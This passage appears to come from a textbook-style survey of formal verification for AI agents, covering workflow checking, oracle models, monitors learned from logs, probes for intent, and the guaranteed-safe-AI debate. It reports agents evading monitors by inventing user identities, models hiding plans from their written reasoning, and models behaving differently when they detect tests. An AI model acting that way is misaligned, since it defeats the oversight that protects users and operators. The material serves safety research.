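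On the 10 × 10 grid, Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP but could check the policy's Markov chain. The laptop could therefore compute Pπ but not Pmax or Pmin. Estimating intent with the intention quotient requires all three, because the quotient compares the agent's policy with the best and worst possible policies.

The network's whole input also has to be part of the state. If a trading network reads the last 100 prices and each price can take ten values, the price histories alone give 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. Gross and colleagues group input values and let the modified policy take any action that the network would take for at least one value in the group. This gives a smaller MDP with best-case and worst-case probabilities, but the tool still has to query the network for every value it groups.

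*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applied the tool to policies for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The benchmark's MDP is small enough for exact checking, so the researchers could compute hard limits on what any policy can achieve in it. Whether those limits also apply to real patients depends on how well the MDP's states and probabilities describe them.

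### Checking the workflow around a language model

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a database or sending an email. Developers often arrange these actions in a fixed workflow. A trading agent, for example, might read market data, ask the language model for a decision, ask a person for approval and then place the order. This workflow is a finite graph, even though the language model inside it is not.

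*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts such graphs automatically from four popular frameworks for building agents. The tool then looks for structural defects, such as a step that leads nowhere. In one email agent, the developer added a step that drafts replies to ordinary messages but forgot to connect it to the step that sends replies. The tool returns the path to the dead end as a counterexample.

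The tool can also check that a person approves every sensitive action. It deletes all the approval steps from the graph and checks whether a sensitive action is still reachable from the start. If one is, some path avoids approval. To check rules about the order of events, the tool combines the graph with an automaton and searches for a violation, as earlier sections described for safety properties.

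Xavier and colleagues tested 18 workflows. Five of them (27%) had structural defects, and ten (55%) failed the requirement for human approval. These figures don't show how common such faults are in practice, because the researchers wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included defects. The approval figure also comes from a weaker check than the one just described. It tests only whether the workflow contains a human step anywhere, so a workflow could pass with an approval step on a branch unrelated to the sensitive action. In one framework, the tool recognises human steps by the word "human" in their names, so it misses an approval step called "manager_review".

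Some of the rules have faults too. One example policy, meant to require approval for deploying software, is

deploy → F approve.

This formula asks for approval after deployment. A workflow that deploys the software first and asks for permission later would satisfy it.

The tool checks a graph of 5,000 steps in about a tenth of a second, so it can handle graphs far larger than the test workflows, which had 5 to 12 steps. But many agents decide their next steps as they go, so there is no complete graph to check before they run. Even when the graph is fixed, the tool checks only which steps can follow which. It would pass a workflow in which the language model proposes a spoofing order and a person approves it, because the steps occur in the right sequence.

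### Treating the language model as an oracle

An engineer can also assume that the language model may return anything. In the transition system, the state where the model answers then has one outgoing step for each answer that the surrounding software accepts. Computer scientists call such a component an oracle.

Suppose a trading agent reaches the exchange only through a small program called a gateway. The gateway accepts three commands: place, cancel and wait. It rejects orders above 100 units and refuses to cancel an order in its first second. Some requirements then hold whatever the language model answers:

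| Requirement | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No order exceeds 100 units | Holds | The gateway rejects larger orders |
| The agent never cancels an order in its first second | Holds | The gateway refuses the command |
| Every order is eventually filled or cancelled | Fails | The language model may answer "wait" for ever |
| The agent never places an order that it plans to cancel | Can't be checked | An arbitrary oracle has no plan to label |

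The first two results are strong because they hold even if the language model is confused, malicious text has hijacked it, or the firm replaces it with another model. For the same reason, they give no information about the language model itself, such as whether it is honest or spoofing.

The firm could rule out cancellations by removing "cancel" from the gateway, but an honest agent would then be unable to withdraw its orders when prices moved against it. The firm could instead let fixed code cancel orders whenever the price moves by a certain amount. A language model might then learn to predict these cancellations and place orders just before them.

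*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) makes the same assumption about "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. It treats the language model as an adversary limited only by its tool-calling interface, and explicitly leaves the model itself unverified.

*AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) combines the oracle idea with 23 LTL templates for agents. The most successful version in its experiment checked logs of finished runs, so a pass covers only the run in the log. The experiment did not test proofs that cover every possible answer. On 15 invented scenarios with an agent built on GPT-4-turbo, this version scored 86.67% (13 of 15). A simpler method, which checks fixed conditions before and after each action, scored 80% (12 of 15), and the difference was not statistically significant. A version that monitored the agent live scored 6.67%, because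 the violations stretched over more steps than its time limits allowed.

The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and some of its figures are inconsistent. For example, it reports that one baseline scored 4.00%, 13.33% and 26.67% in three runs, but gives the mean as 13.33% instead of 14.67%. These results are therefore very weak evidence for the method.

One of Fang's formulas also forbids more than intended. In the scenario, a user asks the agent to delete a temporary file and email a summary to a manager. Fang counts this as a violation because nobody approves the email between the two steps. But the formula, ¬F(delete ∧ F email), has no exception for approval, so it would forbid the email even if somebody had approved it.

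### Checking a written plan

Some agents write a plan before they act. A plan is finite, so an engineer can turn it into a transition system. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, had a language model do the translation. They used planning problems from PlanBench, a benchmark for language models, and asked whether each plan was valid:

1. The language model reads the problem and the plan in English.
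2. It writes a NuSMV model in which each fact is a yes-or-no variable. Each action has a guard and effects on the variables. A further variable keeps the actions in order.
3. It writes the goal as an LTL formula, F goal.
4. NuSMV checks whether the plan reaches the goal.

The researchers compared this with asking the same language model directly whether the plan was valid. The F1 score combines the share of plans judged valid that really were valid with the share of valid plans that the method recognised.

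| Language model | Method | No verdict | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | With NuSMV | 34.61% | 52.06% | 51.48% |
| GPT-4o | Direct judgement | 0% | 80.37% | 79.95% |
| GPT-5 | With NuSMV | 6.87% | 95.89% | 96.30% |
| GPT-5 | Direct judgement | 0% | 99.59% | 99.65% |

GPT-5 reached an F1 of 96.3% with the model checker NuSMV, but it did better without it and took about a third of the time. The score also excludes the 6.87% of cases with no verdict. If we count those as wrong, accuracy with NuSMV falls to about 89%.

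Ramani and colleagues value the checker because it gives a formal guarantee, which a direct judgement can't provide. But the guarantee covers only the NuSMV model, and they found that some of the models GPT-5 wrote passed the check even though they did not fully reflect the original plan. The approach would be more convincing if engineers wrote the description of the actions once, checked it carefully and left only the list of actions to the language model.

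When checking for spoofing, if the agent's written plan is to place a large order, wait for the price to move and then cancel the order, the engineer could set cancel_planned directly from the plan. That label is right only if the agent follows the plan and has written down everything it intends to do.

### Learning a Markov model from logs

If nobody can write a model of the agent's behaviour, a program can estimate one from logs. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, do this before the agent goes into service:

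1. Experts choose a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". A state is a combination of these facts.
2. The program counts how often each state follows each other state in the logs. In one example, the stove came on in 31 of 184 steps from a certain state, a probability of about 0.17.
3. While the agent runs, PRISM computes the probability that it will stay safe from its current state.
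4. If that probability falls below a threshold, the program intervenes, for example by adding a warning to the language model's instructions.

If a rare event never appears in the logs, raw counts give it a probability of 0. Suppose an order agent's logs contain 100 steps from the state "resting": 70 waits, 30 fills and no cancellations. Wang and colleagues add 1 to the count of every step that the experts consider possible, which gives a cancellation a probability of 1/103, or about 0.01, instead of 0.

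In tests with a simulated household agent, warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agent completed 80.4% as many tasks as before. Stopping the agent instead of warning it reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with warnings.

Wang and colleagues also tested driving software that combined neural networks with hand-written rules and contained no language model. At a threshold that caused no false alarms, warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before a violation. A warning of 0.01 seconds is useless, so the headline figure is a poor guide to how much warning a driver could count on.

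A theorem guarantees that, with enough logs, the estimated probability is probably close to the true one. Wang and colleagues learned each driving model from 30 runs, far too few for this guarantee to apply. The required number of visits to each state grows with the square of a factor that measures how much small errors in the steps can distort the final probability. For driving, that factor was between about 10 million and 100 million.

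The theorem also assumes that the agent behaves like a Markov chain over the chosen states. Suppose 80% of an agent's orders are honest and always end in a fill, while the other 20% are spoofs that always end in a cancellation. If the states don't record the agent's plan, the learned chain gives every resting order a 20% chance of cancellation. The true chance is 0% for an honest order and 100% for a spoof, and collecting more logs won't fix the error.

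Koohestani's AgentGuard builds an MDP of the agent's behaviour, updates it while the agent runs, and checks it with the model checker Storm. In the example, the agent repairs faulty software, and Storm estimates its chance of success and how many more steps it will need. Koohestani presents this as a proof of concept and reports no measurements of the estimates' accuracy. Developers still have to define the states by hand.

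The estimate of success can also overstate the actual agent's chance of success, because it uses the highest probability under any policy. In Koohestani's example, the agent follows up a hypothesis by searching the code 75% of the time and by looking for similar code 25% of the time, but the maximum is calculated as if the agent made the best choice every time. An engineer who wants to predict this agent's behaviour should use the observed frequencies, which turn the MDP into a Markov chain.

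With both numbers and the minimum, an engineer could calculate the intention quotient from logs alone, provided the logs include alternative actions. If a trading agent has cancelled every order it placed, its logs contain no evidence of what would have happened if it had waited.

### How much evidence there is

Dantas and colleagues graded the evidence behind nine main claims in their survey of 38 studies. They used GRADE, a system from medicine that rates how certain a finding is. Two claims were rated "Moderate" and the other seven "Very Low", the lowest rating. Most of the claims rest on one or two studies in narrow domains.

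None of the 38 studies used model checking on realistic long tasks, such as software repairs that may take hundreds of actions. The verified systems handled tasks of 5 to 30 actions. These limits come from the checking methods, so better language models won't necessarily remove them. A more capable agent may make checking harder by taking on longer tasks.

Blocking unsafe actions may also achieve less than it seems to. In one study of agents that handle customer transactions, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. They often found another unsafe route, for example by inventing a user's identity to get past a check. Another study had better results with a method that makes the language model produce a permitted action in place of a forbidden one. GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and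 its task score rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. The effect of enforcement on task performance may therefore depend on whether the agent gets a usable alternative, but the two studies differ in too many ways to settle this.

Dantas and colleagues report weaknesses in the survey. Only one person selected the studies. When three of the researchers repeated the search in September 2026, they found only 13 of the original 38 studies. They also found ten earlier papers, including AgentGuard, that they agreed belonged in the survey. The survey is still a fair guide to how thin the evidence is, but its percentages could easily change.

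### Where an intent label could come from

None of these methods creates the label cancel_planned. Fang's templates include a rule that the agent must never give a deceptive response, but the paper doesn't explain how the software would recognise one. For a neural network, the two most direct sources for such a label are the reasoning it writes down and the numbers inside it. By 2026, research suggested that both provide useful evidence, but that neither is reliable enough to treat as the truth.

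Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. A second program could read this text and set cancel_planned whenever it describes a plan to cancel. A plan in the text is fairly strong evidence of intent, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't intend to cancel. When researchers slip a hint into a question, for example, language models often use the hint without mentioning it. Written reasoning is more informative when a task is so hard that the model has to work through it in writing. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave the plan out of its text and still carry it out.

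Asking the model to review its own plan doesn't solve the problem. Dantas and colleagues point out that a model can justify an unsafe plan it generated.

The other source is the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. An engineer could tell a language model to place some orders intending to trade and others intending to cancel, record the activations each time, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. Probes often work well on cases like their training examples but less well on new ones. For example, a probe might learn to detect the *instruction* to spoof, and then miss spoofing by a model that had discovered it without being told. To test for this, the engineer would need reliably labelled examples of uninstructed spoofing, but the lack of such labels is why the engineer needed a probe.

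Even an accurate probe can cause an honest agent to violate a temporal formula. Suppose the probe detects 95% of spoofing orders and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and one order in a thousand is a spoof. In a million orders, it correctly flags 950 spoofs and wrongly flags 9,990 honest orders, so fewer than 9% of its alarms are right. If the engineer uses the probe's output as the label cancel_planned in G ¬(order ∧ cancel_planned), an honest agent has a 63% chance of violating the formula within 100 orders, assuming the errors are independent. It would make more sense to limit how often the label appears than to ban it.

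The engineer can also look for intent in behaviour, for example by comparing runs in which orders do and don't move the price. This doesn't require reading the network's text or activations. But some language models can recognise a test and behave differently in it, so the comparison is convincing only if the model can't easily tell the simulated market from the real one.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

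Some researchers want to go further and prove that an AI system's effects on the world are acceptable. In 2024, a group that included David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell proposed this under the name "guaranteed safe AI". Their approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
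- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, which others can check.

The guarantee can be quantitative, for example that the probability of a particular harm is below one in a million per year. Proponents argue that nobody has to understand the neural network to get such a guarantee. A powerful but untrusted AI system could propose a policy with a proof, and a simple program could check the proof, as with the certificates for model checkers.

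Critics accept that such a proof would be valid but doubt the world model. Engineers can describe an exchange's rules precisely. They have no comparable theory of how thousands of traders will react to an order, let alone how people will respond to advice or how a new chemical will affect the body. A small chance of a serious error in the model can overwhelm the guarantee. If harm has a probability of at most one in a million when the model is right, and the model has a 1% chance of being seriously wrong, then all we can conclude is

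P(harm) ≤ 0.01 + 0.000001.

Critics add that errors in the world model are likely to cause harm, because a system that searches the model for the best policy will tend to favour policies that exploit those errors. For example, if the model wrongly assumes that large orders never move the price, a policy that places enormous orders may look safe and profitable. The specification raises similar doubts, because words such as "harm" are as hard to define as "kill" was in Jilk's example.

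Proponents reply that a world model can allow a wide range of possibilities, as a nondeterministic model does, instead of predicting exactly what will happen. The proof then covers all of them. For requirements on single traces, the only error that extra behaviour can cause is a wrongly reported violation. This answers part of the objection, but a model broad enough to include everything people might do could make every useful policy impossible to prove safe. In the earlier example of the trading obligation, allowing other traders one extra step left no safe states.

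They also propose monitoring the world model during use. If events occur that are impossible or very unlikely under the model, the system switches to a simple backup policy. This suits a trading program, which can usually stop placing orders. It helps less with a car at high speed, or with harm that nobody notices until much later.

Proponents also point out that every other method of assurance relies on assumptions about the world. Someone who tests a system assumes, often without writing it down, that future conditions will resemble the tests. Others can at least criticise and improve an explicit world model. This is a good argument for building world models, but it doesn't justify a figure such as one in a million without evidence of how often the model is wrong.

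Proponents and critics are closest on narrow tasks. Most critics would accept a proof about a gateway or a railway signal, where engineers control much of the environment and can test the rest. The two sides disagree about general-purpose systems that give advice, write software or conduct research. Proponents hope AI will help scientists build much better world models for such systems and that many tasks can be confined to settings people understand well. Critics expect the most valuable uses to fall outside those settings. The disagreement can't be settled from the studies in this section, because they all concern small models, fixed interfaces or short tasks.
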